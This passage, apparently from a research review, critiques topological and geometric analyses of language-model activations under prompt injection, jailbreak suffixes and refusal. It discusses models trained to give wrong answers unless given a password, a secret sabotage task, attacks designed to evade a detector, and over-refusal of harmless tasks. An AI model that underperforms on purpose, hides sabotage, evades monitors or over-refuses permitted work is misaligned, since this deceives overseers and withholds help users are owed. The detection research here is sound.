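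Fay and colleagues say that linear probes already separate clean from attacked activations well, and that barcodes complement them by describing how the two groups differ geometrically. This is more modest than claiming to detect attacks, and the batch design suits it. But the classifier's accuracy only weakly supports this claim, since almost any systematic difference between the pools would produce it. The claim depends on whether loops describe something that simpler measures of spread miss.

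### Models that underperform without a password

To test whether the pattern extends to other kinds of adversarial influence, Fay and colleagues trained Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B to hide their knowledge. The training data included each of 3,347 questions about hazardous topics in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity twice, once with a password and a correct answer, and once without the password and with an incorrect answer. They call the models "elicited" when the password is present and "locked" when it is absent. A locked model gives wrong answers instead of declining, so this experiment also doesn't compare refused prompts with answered ones.

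The classifier again separated the two states perfectly, but the direction of the difference was inconsistent. In Llama, the locked state had fewer loops, and they formed at larger scales, as expected from the signature. In Mistral, this held only in the early layers. By the last layer, loops in the elicited state, in which the model answered honestly, formed at scales 14.65 larger on average and lasted 0.65 longer.

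Fay and colleagues acknowledge that the effect of mean H0 death on the classifier changes sign across Mistral's layers. At four of the five layers, a lower value pushed the classifier towards "locked", whereas in the injection experiment it pushed the classifier towards "clean". A detector trained on injected prompts could therefore mistake a locked model for a normal one. These results support the claim that both kinds of adversarial influence leave a detectable difference, but not that the difference is the same.

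The sample size is also unclear. If each question supplied one activation per state, there were at most 3,347 activations to draw from, too few for subsamples of 4,096 different points. In that case, the barcodes must come from smaller subsamples or from clouds with repeated points. Either would affect the statistics. For example, each repeated point adds an H0 bar of length zero.

### Attacks written to avoid detection

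Fay and colleagues also tested attacks from LLMail-Inject, a public competition in which participants tried to get past several defences, including one based on TaskTracker. The competition data had no clean counterparts, so the researchers generated 100 with a language model and checked them by hand. They then compared activations at layer 16 of Mistral 7B.

| Statistic | Clean | Attacked |
|---|---|---|
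| Number of H0 bars | 64 | 50 |
| Median H0 death | 56.07 | 58.85 |
| Mean H0 death | 55.43 | 51.73 |
| Number of loops | 12 | 4 |
| Median loop birth | 69.36 | 84.92 |
| Median loop death | 71.59 | 86.20 |

Fay and colleagues conclude that the signature survives attacks designed to evade detection. The drop in the number of loops and the later births are consistent with this. But the mean H0 death, the most influential statistic in the main experiment, moved in the opposite direction to the signature. They attribute this to a few attacked activations that lie very close together, and prefer the median because such points affect it less.

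A cloud of 100 distinct points has 99 finite H0 bars, so counts of 64 and 50 imply that the clouds differed in size and either had fewer points or contained repeats. Smaller clouds usually have fewer loops. The gap between median birth and median death also narrowed from 2.23 to 1.28, which may mean that the loops were shorter-lived, although the gap between medians need not equal the median lifetime. People wrote the attacks while a model wrote the clean messages, so authorship may explain some of the difference. With so few points, the test is only weak evidence that the signature is robust.

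### Following each neuron between layers

A second analysis builds a barcode from a single prompt. For each pair of neighbouring layers, it plots one point for every coordinate (or "neuron", in Fay and colleagues' term) of the activation. If coordinate 7 has the value 0.3 at one layer and 0.4 at the next, its point is (0.3, 0.4). For Mistral, each pair of layers gives a cloud of 4,096 points. Most lie near the diagonal because each layer usually changes a coordinate only slightly. Points for coordinates that change more lie farther from the diagonal and can form loops.

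These barcodes were computed for 1,000 clean and 1,000 attacked prompts to compare the average total length of the loops. In Mistral, clean prompts had more total loop length in early layers, but attacked prompts had more from around layer 12. The same switch happened at about layer 15 in Llama 3 8B, while in Phi-3 mini clean prompts had more throughout. The idea that attacks simplify the geometry therefore fits the early layers of Mistral and Llama but not their later ones.

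This analysis has better controls than the main one. The researchers rescaled the activations to a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one, and the difference remained, so overall scale cannot explain it. They also shuffled the coordinates, so that coordinate 7 at one layer might be paired with coordinate 2,150 at the next. The difference then disappeared, so it depends on how particular coordinates change between layers, not only on the overall distribution of values. When they paired layers ten apart instead of neighbouring ones, the unshuffled and shuffled results largely overlapped.

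However, the shuffling control does not establish that loops are the relevant feature, because shuffling also removes the correlation between layers, which affects the loops. After rescaling, if the values at two layers have correlation ρ, the variance of the points across the diagonal is 1 − ρ. A fall in correlation from 0.98 to 0.95 would widen the cloud from about 0.14 to 0.22 and tend to lengthen its loops. Comparing the barcodes with the plain correlation between layers would show whether the loops add information.

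Fay and colleagues also suggest a way to find informative layers without knowing which prompts are attacks. Clean and attacked prompts tended to differ most in the layers where loop length varied most across all prompts, with rank correlations of 0.50 to 0.93 in three models. Part of this correlation follows from how variance is calculated. With equal numbers of clean and attacked prompts, the total variance is the average within-group variance plus a quarter of the squared difference between the group means. If the variance within each group is 1 and the means differ by 2, the total variance is 2. If only 1% of the prompts are attacks, it is about 1.04, so the method would work much less well where attacks are rare.

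### Opposite results under the same name

Tsai, Subramanian and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Vulnerability*, report topological compression in much smaller models that have had no refusal training, including BERT, RoBERTa and DistilGPT2. They prefixed ordinary prompts with either warnings meant to make a model underperform or instructions meant to make it run malicious code. They used 20 samples per condition for the code attacks and up to 50 for the warnings.

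They treated the tokens of one prompt as points and computed the distances from attention weights, which determine how much each token draws on the others. For each pair of tokens, they averaged the weights in both directions and subtracted the result from 1, so tokens with strong attention between them are close together. Unlike the main barcodes of Fay and colleagues, which describe relations between prompts, the resulting barcode describes relations within a single prompt.

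| | Fay and colleagues | Tsai and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| What each point represents | One prompt | One token |
| Distance | Between activations | Based on attention |
| Loops under attack form at | Larger scales | Smaller scales |
| Loops under attack last | Longer | Less long |
| Number of loops under attack | Usually lower | Higher at its peak |

Tsai and colleagues define topological compression by three signs: shorter-lived loops, tighter clustering of births and deaths, and an earlier peak in the number of loops. For the warnings, the peak came at a scale of about 0.011 instead of 0.013. The peak was also higher than for clean prompts, which is hard to reconcile with their general description of compression as a loss of complexity. They still present their findings as consistent with those of Fay and colleagues.

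The two teams measured different things, so their results do not contradict each other. But the loops changed in opposite directions, so the results cannot count as two confirmations of one signature. If longer-lived and shorter-lived loops both qualify as topological compression, almost any change in a barcode would. To claim that a signature is general, researchers need to choose a statistic and predict the direction of its change before they look at a new attack.

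Prompt length could also explain the attention results. An added warning or instruction gives the attacked prompt more tokens, and so more points and potentially more loops. It also spreads each token's attention over more text, since a token's attention weights sum to 1. Adding harmless text of the same length to clean prompts would separate these effects from those of the attack. The researchers also found average bottleneck distances of 0.0021 to 0.0092 between the barcodes of clean and attacked prompts, depending on the model and the attack. Judging whether these distances are large requires knowing the typical distance between two clean prompts.

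They acknowledge several limits, including the size of the models, the narrow range of attacks and the exclusive focus on attention. The last two matter most here because the attacks and measurements differ too much from those of the larger study to test its findings.

A study of written reasoning gives another reason to doubt that adversarial behaviour always simplifies topology. Kapulkin and Kershaw (2026), in *Reasoning is topologically simple*, gave a DeepSeek model 26 tasks, with and without a secret sabotage task. They connected words that appeared in the same sentence and measured how long loops of words lasted as the text went on, relative to shuffled text. The average rose from 0.363 to 0.449 with sabotage, rising in 19 of the 26 tasks. Sabotage therefore made the text look more topologically complex, although the study did not measure activations.

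### Raw activations or learned features

Some researchers in topological data analysis doubt that barcodes of raw activations can reveal much about language models. A single activation combines information about topic, wording, grammar and more, so a loop in a cloud of activations has no obvious meaning. They recommend first breaking activations down into learned features with a sparse autoencoder, then studying the shape those features form. Researchers can interpret each part of that shape by reading the text that activates the features there.

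The main study does little to resolve the worry about meaning, since Fay and colleagues say they did not try to interpret the loops they found. They argue that barcodes serve a different purpose from sparse autoencoders. A barcode describes the relationships among many activations, whereas a sparse autoencoder splits up one activation at a time. Barcode statistics can also be computed for any model, while an autoencoder's learned features are specific to one. However, the statistics need rescaling before their sizes can be compared across models, because activation lengths differ widely.

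In the experiments, classifiers that used a sparse autoencoder often did worse than classifiers on raw activations. At layer 8 of Mistral, the accuracy of logistic regression fell from 99.5% to 62%. But this autoencoder reduced 4,096 numbers to 128, which discards a lot of information. Interpretability researchers normally use autoencoders with many more features than the activation has coordinates, so the comparison does not test the objection.

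Work on model compression gives better evidence that raw activations can be useful. In *Persistent Topological Features in Large Language Models*, Gardinazzi, Viswanathan and colleagues used zigzag persistence, a version of persistent homology that follows features from layer to layer. The cloud at each layer comes from the same prompts, so a hole that lasts through many layers means that those prompts keep a similar arrangement. They used this to choose which layers to remove from a model, with results comparable to those of leading methods. Fayyazi and colleagues read the findings less favourably and stress that removing even the least important layers substantially reduced performance. On either reading, topology helped to identify redundant layers but did not explain what the holes meant. A claim about refusal would need that explanation, or at least a comparison that rules out topic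 and wording as explanations.

### Prompt form, attack and refusal

Wording can separate two groups of prompts long before a model has computed anything related to refusal. For example, *Question, Then Affirm* uses three prompt forms: a statement, a question, and a question followed by "Yes". A simple classifier that assigned each prompt to the nearest group average identified the form of at least 323 of the 324 prompts at each of the model's 64 layers.

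By contrast, the AUC for separating refused from answered prompts first exceeded 0.95 at layer 31 and reached at least 0.996 in layers 50 to 55. From layer 46 onwards, the direction from statement to question had a cosine of about −0.6 with the refusal direction. Form and refusal were therefore related in the late layers, but the separation in the early layers did not indicate what the model would do. The study did not use persistent homology, but the same problem would affect barcodes of any two groups that differ in form.

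Abdelnabi and colleagues controlled for this problem in prompt injection by rewriting the clean passages to include the same questions as the attacked ones, but as a natural part of the text. An attacked passage might contain an instruction to name the capital of France, while its clean counterpart might mention that readers may be wondering what the capital is, and then give the answer. In Phi-3 mini, a linear probe's AUC was only 0.618 at the first layer and 0.577 at the eighth, but 0.989 at the sixteenth. Without the questions in the clean passages, it had been 0.98 at the first layer.

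Most of the early separation thus came from the presence of a question, while the later separation reflected whether the text addressed the question to the model. Barcodes of these matched passages would test topological compression much more strictly than the original comparison did, particularly the claim that compression begins early in the network.

Even the later signal concerns instructions rather than refusal. Abdelnabi and colleagues found that activations shifted by similar amounts whether or not the models carried out the injected tasks. Fay and colleagues sorted attacked prompts into executed, refused and ignored for a separate measure of local spread, but they pooled all three groups when computing barcodes.

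The same data could support a closer test that compares barcodes of refused and executed injections, with equal numbers of points and the same mix of injected tasks in both point clouds. The results would still need careful interpretation, because refusing an injection differs from refusing a user. A model can decline the hidden task and still fully answer the user's question, so a single activation may precede both a refusal and a helpful reply.

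## Clustering and Mapper studies: one refusal region or several

The attack studies used barcodes to compare whole point clouds and did not count the separate pieces within each cloud. Clustering methods are better suited to counting them because they sort activations into groups of near neighbours. Researchers who applied these methods to harmful or refused prompts usually found several groups. However, most of the groups follow topic, task or wording, and a model could use the same rule to refuse prompts in all of them.

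### Sub-clusters in six small models

In *Refusal Behavior in Large Language Models*, Hildebrandt, Maier and colleagues (2025) recorded last-token activations from six chat models in the Llama 3.2, Qwen2 and Bloom families, the largest with 3.2 billion parameters. They reduced each activation to a few coordinates with principal component analysis (PCA), and also with t-SNE and UMAP, two plotting methods that keep near neighbours close but preserve larger distances less well.

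In the t-SNE and UMAP plots, harmful prompts split into sub-clusters at layer 11 of Qwen2 1.5B. UMAP also split the harmless prompts in Bloom. Hildebrandt and colleagues suggest the harmful sub-clusters may reflect finer categories of harm. They labelled prompts by harmfulness, not by the model's reply, so a sub-cluster may mix refused and answered prompts.

Hildebrandt and colleagues also scored how well PCA, t-SNE and UMAP separated harmful from harmless prompts. The score is 0 when the two classes overlap completely and about −1 when they separate very cleanly. At each model's best layer, it ranged from −0.40 to −0.51 for PCA, −0.60 to −0.73 for t-SNE, and −0.65 to −0.89 for UMAP. They conclude that refusal is non-linear. But they computed the scores after dimensionality reduction, and t-SNE and UMAP tend to pull groups apart, so the better scores may come from the reduction method rather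 than the model.

### Gaps that t-SNE and UMAP create

For each point i, t-SNE converts squared distances into weights,

P(j|i) = exp(−d_ij² / 2σ_i²) / Σ_k exp(−d_ik² / 2σ_i²)

and then looks for an arrangement on the page that reproduces these weights. The width σ_i depends on a setting called perplexity, roughly the number of neighbours each point should have. Adding a constant C to every squared distance multiplies the numerator and every term of the sum by exp(−C / 2σ_i²). This factor cancels, so the plot stays the same.

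Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025) use this fact in *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* to prove that a perfectly clustered plot can come from data with almost no cluster structure. Suppose points lie 1 apart within each of two groups and 10 apart between them. Adding 10,000 to every squared distance changes these distances to about 100.0 and 100.5. The groups are now barely distinguishable, but t-SNE draws the same two clusters.

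Noise in high dimensions has nearly this effect. In the earlier example of a noisy square in 4,096 dimensions, the noise added about 512 to every squared distance. So t-SNE can recover real groups from noisy activations, but the width of a gap in the plot is not a reliable measure of its width in the data.

Both methods can also show gaps that are not in the data. Liu, Ma and Zhong (2024), in *Assessing and improving reliability of neighbor embedding methods*, show that a point's position in the plot can jump as the point moves smoothly from one group towards another. When they ran t-SNE on 500 points sampled from two overlapping Gaussian distributions in a plane, it moved points from the overlap to the edges of two tight clusters. It also broke the data into small fragments, a problem that gets worse at low perplexity.

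PCA has no such jumps. Projection never lengthens distances, so any gap in a PCA plot is at least as wide in the full space. PCA can still hide other gaps by placing one group on top of another. The sub-clusters in Qwen2 would be more convincing if clustering the original activations also produced them, or if they persisted across a range of t-SNE perplexities.

### What a silhouette score measures

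A silhouette score measures grouping without a plot. For each point, let a be its average distance to the other members of its group and b its average distance to the members of the nearest other group. The score is

s = (b − a) / max(a, b)

averaged over all points. It approaches 1 for compact, distant groups, is near 0 for groups with little separation, and is negative when groups overlap. The two squares from the persistent homology example score about 0.89 when each square is a group.

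Now suppose the squares are two tasks, and the model refuses the four prompts in the top row and answers the four in the bottom row. Grouping by row gives a score of −0.20, because each refused prompt is closer on average to the answered prompts than to the other refused ones. But a horizontal line separates the refused prompts from the answered ones, and the refusal region could be everything above that line. So refusal can have a low silhouette score even when the refusal region is in one piece.

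### Over-refusal inside task clusters

Over-refusals in real models resemble the two squares. In *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces*, Maskey, Dras and Naseem (2026) asked Llama 3.1 8B to perform tasks such as translation and sentiment analysis on ordinary, alarming or harmful text. A judge model labelled the replies. Declining to translate an alarming sentence, for example, counted as over-refusal.

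Maskey and colleagues measured how well prompts clustered by task, and the silhouette score reached 0.45 at layer 12. Within a task, the score for separating refused from answered prompts peaked at a later layer, at only 0.17. They computed both scores in the full 4,096 dimensions, so the difference cannot be an artifact of reducing the data for plotting. Over-refused prompts lay among answered prompts from the same task, not with the refused harmful ones.

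Some of the task structure comes from wording, since every prompt for a task used the same instruction. A linear probe identified the task with 80% accuracy at the first layer and 99% by the sixth. The first experiment also had only 48 over-refusals, all from translation and sentiment analysis.

A larger version with 12 tasks and 3,725 prompts produced 233 over-refusals, two-thirds of them from a keyword task. The over-refusal rate ranged from zero for decryption and question answering to 36.7% for translation. At layer 12, over-refused and answered prompts from the same task were about half as far apart, on average, as prompts from different tasks. Task clusters were about as strong in Qwen2.5 7B and Gemma 3 4B, with silhouette scores of 0.55 and 0.45.

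Maskey and colleagues also argue that each task has its own over-refusal direction. In Llama, the best single direction captured 46.9% of the set of over-refusal directions, compared with 79.7% for refusals of harmful prompts. The gap was 32.8 percentage points in Llama but only 4.3 in Qwen and 6.2 in Gemma, so the argument is strong only for Llama. Even in Llama, ablating a single direction computed from refused harmful prompts cut over-refusal from 55% to 25%, so the tasks must share part of the mechanism that produces refusal.

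### Comparing languages

Language could also divide a refusal region. In *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, Ivanova (2026) translated harmful and harmless prompts into Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik and compared them with English and Yoruba in Qwen2.5 14B.

| Language | Silhouette score, harmful against harmless | Harmful prompts answered |
|---|---|---|
| English | 0.356 | 4.9% |
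| Belarusian | 0.169 | 24.7% |
| Yoruba | 0.085 | 61.5% |
| Tajik | 0.065 | 92.0% |
| Bashkir | 0.046 | 87.9% |

Each score compares harmful with harmless prompts in one language. It does not measure whether the languages form separate clusters, or how well refused prompts separate from answered ones. Languages with lower scores mostly show weaker refusal, as we would expect if the model often fails to recognise harm in them.

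The choice of layer may exaggerate the differences. Ivanova computed every score at layer 30, the layer used to extract the English refusal direction. Bashkir's direction was most similar to the English one around layers 35 to 40, and Tajik's around layers 20 to 25.

Ivanova's interventions are more informative about whether the languages share a refusal region. Adding the English direction lowered the share of harmful prompts that the model answered from 88% to 41% in Bashkir and from 92% to 43% in Tajik. A single region spanning the languages would produce this result, but so would separate regions that happen to lie in the same direction from each language's prompts. The study used one model and machine translations, and she was least confident in her checks of the Bashkir text.

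### How Mapper builds a graph

Mapper combines clustering with topology to summarise a point cloud as a graph. An example of a point cloud is eight points around a diamond: (−2, 0), (−1, 1), (0, 2), (1, 1), (2, 0), (1, −1), (0, −2) and (−1, −1).

1. Choose a lens, which is a function that assigns each point one number or a few. Here the lens is the horizontal coordinate, from −2 to 2.
2. Cover the range of the lens with overlapping intervals. Here they run from −2 to −0.5, from −1.5 to 1.5, and from 0.5 to 2.
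3. Cluster the points in each interval separately, using all their coordinates. Here, two points belong to the same cluster if steps of at most 1.5 connect them. The outer intervals each contain one cluster, and the middle interval contains two, at the top and bottom of the diamond.
4. Draw a node for every cluster, and connect two nodes if their clusters share a point.

The resulting graph is a ring of four nodes, which matches the loop in the data. Other settings give different graphs for the same points. If the intervals meet at −0.5 and 0.5 without overlapping, no clusters share a point, and the graph becomes four disconnected nodes. If the intervals overlap as before but clustering links points up to 2.1 apart, the two middle clusters merge, and the graph becomes a line of three nodes with no loop.

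### Disconnected regions in an offensive-language classifier

Rair, Goupil and colleagues (2025), in *When Annotators Disagree, Topology Explains*, applied Mapper to a RoBERTa-Large model they had fine-tuned to label tweets as offensive or not. This classifier writes no replies and so cannot refuse, which makes the study relevant only as an example of what Mapper can find.

Rair and colleagues studied a classifier of offensive tweets, using tweets labelled by five people each. They built Mapper graphs from the final-layer vectors that the classifier uses for its predictions, with six different lenses, each covered by 40 intervals with 30% overlap. The graphs had many disconnected components, and tweets that the model called offensive appeared in several of them, whereas UMAP had shown the offensive tweets as one compact cluster.

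The model gave the same prediction to the tweets within nearly every component. On the most disputed tweets, where the annotators had split three to two, 98% of components had at least 90% agreement among the model's predictions, but only 31.5% had that much agreement among the annotators' majority labels. Rair and colleagues conclude that the model divides each class into separate regions and makes confident predictions within them, even where people disagree.

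The high agreement in predictions is partly expected, because the model computes each prediction from the same vector that Mapper clusters, and neighbouring vectors usually receive the same label. A component can also contain as few as two tweets, which makes uniform predictions more likely. The result was weaker in other classifiers, with uniform predictions in only 54% to 69% of components in BERT-Base and 63% to 67% in DistilBERT.

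The components also may not be truly separate. RoBERTa-Large had a silhouette score of 0.825 on tweets that all five annotators labelled alike. If this score compares offensive with inoffensive tweets, as seems likely, each class was mostly compact, and Mapper's settings may have created some of the divisions within a class.

Rair and colleagues warn that the graph depends on those settings. More than 50 intervals broke it into isolated nodes, while fewer than 30 hid local structure. Too little overlap also split the graph, and too much added spurious connections. They chose their values after inspecting the graphs, and they advise readers to treat the patterns as relative, "not as fixed geometric ground truths".

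The clustering step also discards points that it labels as noise. With some lenses it discarded more than a quarter of the tweets, and ambiguous tweets near the boundary were among the most likely to be discarded. Keeping those tweets might connect two components. A Mapper study of refusal would therefore need to report which prompts the algorithm discarded and whether the number of components stays the same across lenses and settings.

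### Refused and answered harmful prompts

A small pilot at Dartmouth College addresses refusal more directly because it compares harmful prompts that the model refused with harmful prompts that it answered. In *The Geometry of Jailbreaks*, Xu added an optimised attack suffix to each of 800 harmful prompts and gave them to Llama 3.2 1B. The model refused 752 and answered 47. Both groups had suffixes, so the presence of an attack does not distinguish them.

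For each reply, Xu averaged the activations of the first eight tokens and measured the mean distance from this average to the five nearest training examples of each kind. At the ninth layer, where the separation was clearest, a score based on these distances had an AUC of 0.960.

A second measure, the AUPRC, averages precision (the share of flagged cases that are correct) over different cut-offs. It was only 0.587, while chance would give about 0.06 because 14 of the 240 harmful test prompts were answered. At the chosen cut-off, the accuracy was 0.883, lower than the roughly 0.94 from labelling every prompt as refused. Together with the F1 score of 0.481, this accuracy implies that the detector flagged 13 of the 14 answered prompts but also 27 refused ones.

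Refused test replies were close together, at an average distance of 1.33 from their nearest refused neighbours. Answered replies were on average 2.98 from their nearest answered neighbours and 2.91 from the nearest refused ones, so Xu describes the region of harmful compliance as diffuse. Sample size may contribute, because there were only 33 answered training examples and 526 refused ones, and neighbours are farther apart in a sparse set. Wording probably matters too, because the activations come from the opening tokens, where refusals tend to use similar phrases and answers to different harmful requests have less in common.

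Xu also computed a difference-of-means direction from refusals and answers and added it, multiplied by 1.5, while the model replied to the 14 test prompts it had originally answered. Nine replies became refusals, two became unclear, and the other three did not change. Replies to 50 harmless prompts were unaffected. This suggests that the difference between the groups affects refusal, but the sample is tiny and Xu did not compare the result with random directions. The pilot also did not test whether either group had several pieces.

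### Fragmented topics or a fragmented decision

Refused prompts would probably form topic clusters even if the model used a single refusal rule. *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (2026) describes a linear readout of ten harm categories from the last-token activation, the same vector its method uses to read a refusal score. On harmful prompts alone, the AUC ranged from 0.889 for harassment to 0.972 for hate, and the average was already 0.903 at the first block. Joad and colleagues found that directions computed from different refusal categories also differ, although adding any of them had a similar effect on refusal.

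One result looks more like a divided refusal region. Khindkar and Povarova found an axis in Gemma 2 9B that separates harmful requests from questions about the model itself. The model refused both. Harmful requests averaged 81 along this axis, questions about the model averaged −78, and ordinary questions, which the model answered, averaged 3. A model that refused prompts beyond a threshold in either direction and answered those in between would produce this pattern.

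But any three groups that are equally far apart would do the same. In an equilateral triangle, the third corner projects onto the midpoint of the opposite side without lying between the other two. Khindkar and Povarova also fitted the axis to only ten prompts per group. Their ablation experiment separates the two kinds of refusal less clearly than its refusal rates suggest. After they removed features linked to questions about the model, a judge model labeled 40% of replies as direct refusals, down from 65%, and 50% as evasive, up from 35%. Only the remaining 10% were neither.

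A better test would use refused and answered harmful prompts on the same topics, in equal numbers and similar wording. If both groups split into the same clusters, topic explains the split, but if only the refused prompts do, refusal is a more likely cause. Researchers could also train a probe on all but one topic and test it on the one left out. Success would suggest a shared boundary, while failure could mean separate refusal regions or a single region with a curved boundary.

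The matched prompts in *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* come close to this design. Unsafe requests and requests beyond the model's knowledge were less similar to each other than their answerable counterparts were. In Llama 3 8B, the average cosine similarity was 0.898 for the refused pairs and 0.938 for the answered pairs, so refusal did not group the two kinds of prompt into one tight cluster. But a probe for refusal of either kind beat a shuffled-label baseline by about 0.45 AUC, while a probe for the part specific to each kind beat its baseline by only about 0.11. Much of the boundary thus appears shared, although harm and refusal coincide in the unsafe prompts.

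Matched prompts still give only a point cloud, so testing whether two clusters of refused prompts belong to one region requires moving an activation gradually from one cluster to the other and checking the model's response at each step. If the model refuses at every step, the clusters very likely belong to the same region. If it answers somewhere along a straight line, a curved path may still connect them.

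## Intrinsic dimension of refused and harmful prompts

A cluster of refused prompts may lie along a thin curve in activation space or spread in dozens of independent directions. Intrinsic dimension distinguishes these cases, while counting clusters does not. Researchers have estimated intrinsic dimension for malicious and benign prompts, though apparently not for refused and answered ones. The closest result applies a related measure of spread to refused prompt injections.

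### Three numbers called dimension

*A Survey and Comparative Evaluation of Intrinsic Dimension Estimators* (Bi and Lafaye De Micheaux, 2025) distinguishes the intrinsic dimension of a set of points from its ambient dimension, the number of coordinates each point has. A point on a coiled wire has three coordinates, but its distance along the wire is enough to locate it, so the wire has ambient dimension 3 and intrinsic dimension 1. Activations in Llama 3 8B have ambient dimension 4,096, whatever the prompts.

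The dimension of a concept cone is distinct from intrinsic dimension. Wollschläger and colleagues found five-dimensional cones of directions in which an intervention changes refusal, whereas intrinsic dimension describes how recorded activations differ from one another.

The three numbers can differ even when all of them are small. In the earlier half-plane example, where the model refuses when x + y > 1, suppose the activations of refused prompts all lie on the line segment from (0.6, 0.6) to (1, 1). The activation vector has two entries and the cloud has dimension 1, while the concept cone has dimension 2. In a real model, the cloud could instead have forty dimensions and the cone only one.

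*The Blessing and Curse of Dimensionality in Safety Alignment* (2025) is about the role of the ambient dimension, which some researchers propose to reduce by fine-tuning with a projection to fewer dimensions. Its results are not estimates of the intrinsic dimension of refusal.

### TwoNN: the ratio of two distances

Facco, d'Errico and colleagues (2017) introduced TwoNN in *Estimating the intrinsic dimension of datasets by a minimal neighborhood information*. The method needs only two distances per point, r₁ to the nearest neighbour and r₂ to the second nearest. It relies on the volume of a d-dimensional ball growing as the d-th power of its radius.

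Assume that the density of points is even as far as the second neighbour. The nearest neighbour is then equally likely to lie anywhere in the ball of radius r₂. The chance that it lies within r₂/m of the centre is the ratio of the two volumes, so

P(r₂/r₁ > m) = m^(−d)

The density has cancelled out, which is the main attraction of the method. If μ = r₂/r₁ and F(μ) is the share of points with a ratio of at most μ, then

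d = −ln(1 − F(μ)) / ln μ

Facco and colleagues sort the ratios, plot −ln(1 − F) against ln μ, and fit a straight line through the origin. The slope is the estimated dimension.

Setting F = ½ in the same formula gives d = ln 2 / ln μ when μ is the median ratio. This form also appears in *Patnaik-Pearson intrinsic dimension for internal representations of neural networks* (2026). The formula also implies that the mean of ln μ is 1/d, so a mean log-ratio of 0.1 gives dimension 10.

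| Intrinsic dimension | Mean of ln(r₂/r₁) | Median of r₂/r₁ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1.414 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 1.072 |
| 40 | 0.025 | 1.017 |

In 40 dimensions, the second neighbour is typically less than 2% farther away than the first. Small disturbances to the distances can therefore change the estimate a lot.

### The maximum-likelihood estimator

Elizaveta Levina and Peter Bickel's 2004 estimator uses K neighbours instead of two. Let R be the distance to the K-th neighbour. If density is even inside the ball of radius R, each of the K − 1 closer neighbours has a distance r with probability density d·r^(d−1)/R^d. The log-likelihood of all K − 1 distances is

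(K − 1) ln d + (d − 1) Σ ln r_j − (K − 1) d ln R

Its derivative with respect to d is zero at

d̂ = (K − 1) / Σ ln(R/r_j)

*Manifold-adaptive dimension estimation revisited* (2020) reaches an equivalent formula by multiplying the probabilities of successive neighbour distances.

For example, suppose a prompt's five nearest neighbours are at distances 8.2, 8.9, 9.4, 9.8 and 10. The logarithms of 10 divided by the first four distances are 0.198, 0.117, 0.062 and 0.020. Their mean is 0.099, and the estimated dimension at this point is its reciprocal, 10.1. The formula in Bi and Lafaye De Micheaux's survey divides by K instead of K − 1, which here gives 12.6. The two versions converge as K grows.

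Researchers must also decide how to combine the estimates from different points. If two points have mean log-ratios of 0.05 and 0.15, their local dimensions are 20 and 6.7, which average 13.3. Averaging the log-ratios first gives 0.1, which corresponds to a dimension of 10. *Distributional Results for Model-Based Intrinsic Dimension Estimators* (2021) derives this second method from the likelihood of the whole dataset and credits an earlier comment by David MacKay and Zoubin Ghahramani. In the simulations of *Regularized Maximum Likelihood for Intrinsic Dimension Estimation* (2012), averaging the local dimensions overestimated the true dimension, and averaging their inverses underestimated it.

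### Noise, sample size and uneven density

Noise raises the estimated dimension at short distances. Facco and colleagues placed 50,000 points on a plane and added slight noise in 20 other directions. Subsamples of about 1,000 points gave the correct estimate of 2 because the distances between neighbours were much larger than the noise. With more points, neighbours were close enough for the noise to raise the estimate. Facco and colleagues therefore recommend repeating the estimate at several sample sizes and looking for a range where it stays constant.

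In high dimensions, too few points cause the opposite error, and the maximum-likelihood estimate tends to be too low. Bi and Lafaye De Micheaux explain that the local shape becomes more complicated as the dimension rises, so a reliable estimate needs more neighbours. In a fixed sample, those extra neighbours lie farther away, where the cloud may curve and violate the assumption of a flat, evenly filled ball. A few hundred refused prompts could easily be too few, so dimension estimates, like barcodes, are comparable only between groups of equal size.

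*Geometry-Aware Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Intrinsic Dimension* (2019) identifies uneven sampling as the other main weakness of the maximum-likelihood method. TwoNN is less affected because it needs even density only as far as the second neighbour, but outliers can still distort its estimates. Facco and colleagues estimated a dimension of 6.05 for 2,500 points from a heavy-tailed distribution in 20 dimensions. After they discarded the 10% of points with the largest ratios, the estimate rose to 22.16. For a 14-dimensional cube, the same step changed the estimate only from 14.09 to 13.91.

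Near-duplicates are a likely source of large ratios in prompt datasets. Suppose a tenth of the prompts have a close paraphrase, so that their second neighbour is ten times as far away as their first, while the rest have a mean log-ratio of 0.1. The overall mean rises to 0.32, so the estimated dimension falls from 10 to 3.1. A refusal dataset built from templates could look low-dimensional for this reason alone.

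### Malicious and benign prompts

Viswanathan, Gardinazzi and colleagues (2025), in *The Intrinsic Dimension of Prompts in Internal Representations of Large Language Models*, estimated a separate dimension for every prompt, using its tokens as the points. Their main estimator, GRIDE, extends TwoNN to more distant neighbours, here the second and fourth. They computed the dimension at every layer of Llama 3 8B and trained a logistic regression on these values to separate malicious from benign prompts. Its accuracy on three datasets was 94%, 92% and 90%, compared with 64%, 53% and 80% for Llama Guard 3, Meta's language model for classifying unsafe content.

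The experiment used the pre-trained version of Llama, which had no refusal training, so the classifier must rely on something other than a learned decision to refuse. That may well be how predictable the text is. Viswanathan and colleagues found that a prompt's dimension was higher when the model predicted its tokens less well, and a classifier based on the model's uncertainty reached 96% and 98% on two of the datasets, though only 65% on the third. Differences in the source of the text may also help, since in one dataset the benign examples came from a general text collection and the attacks came from elsewhere.

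These prompts were 500 to 1,000 tokens long. The method generally did worse on shorter prompts, and its accuracy was 60% on jailbreaks of 100 to 200 tokens. Many standard refusal tests use requests of a sentence or two, which are too short for a reliable estimate.

The dimension of one prompt's tokens also differs from that of a refusal point cloud, which has one activation per prompt. Viswanathan and colleagues give typical values of about 10 for the tokens of a single prompt and about 40 for last-token activations pooled across many prompts. Shuffling the words raises the dimension of a single prompt's tokens, but earlier research found that it lowers the dimension of the pooled activations. A result about one kind of cloud may therefore not hold for the other, and the effect may even be reversed.

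### Detecting attacks from dimension and curvature

Yung, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *CurvaLID*, describe a detector that does not use the activations of the model it protects. They convert the words of a prompt to vectors with a small language model, RoBERTa, and pass these to a separate convolutional network that they trained to recognise which of four benign datasets a prompt came from. Each point in their cloud is the 128-number vector that the convolutional network computes for a prompt just before its final layer.

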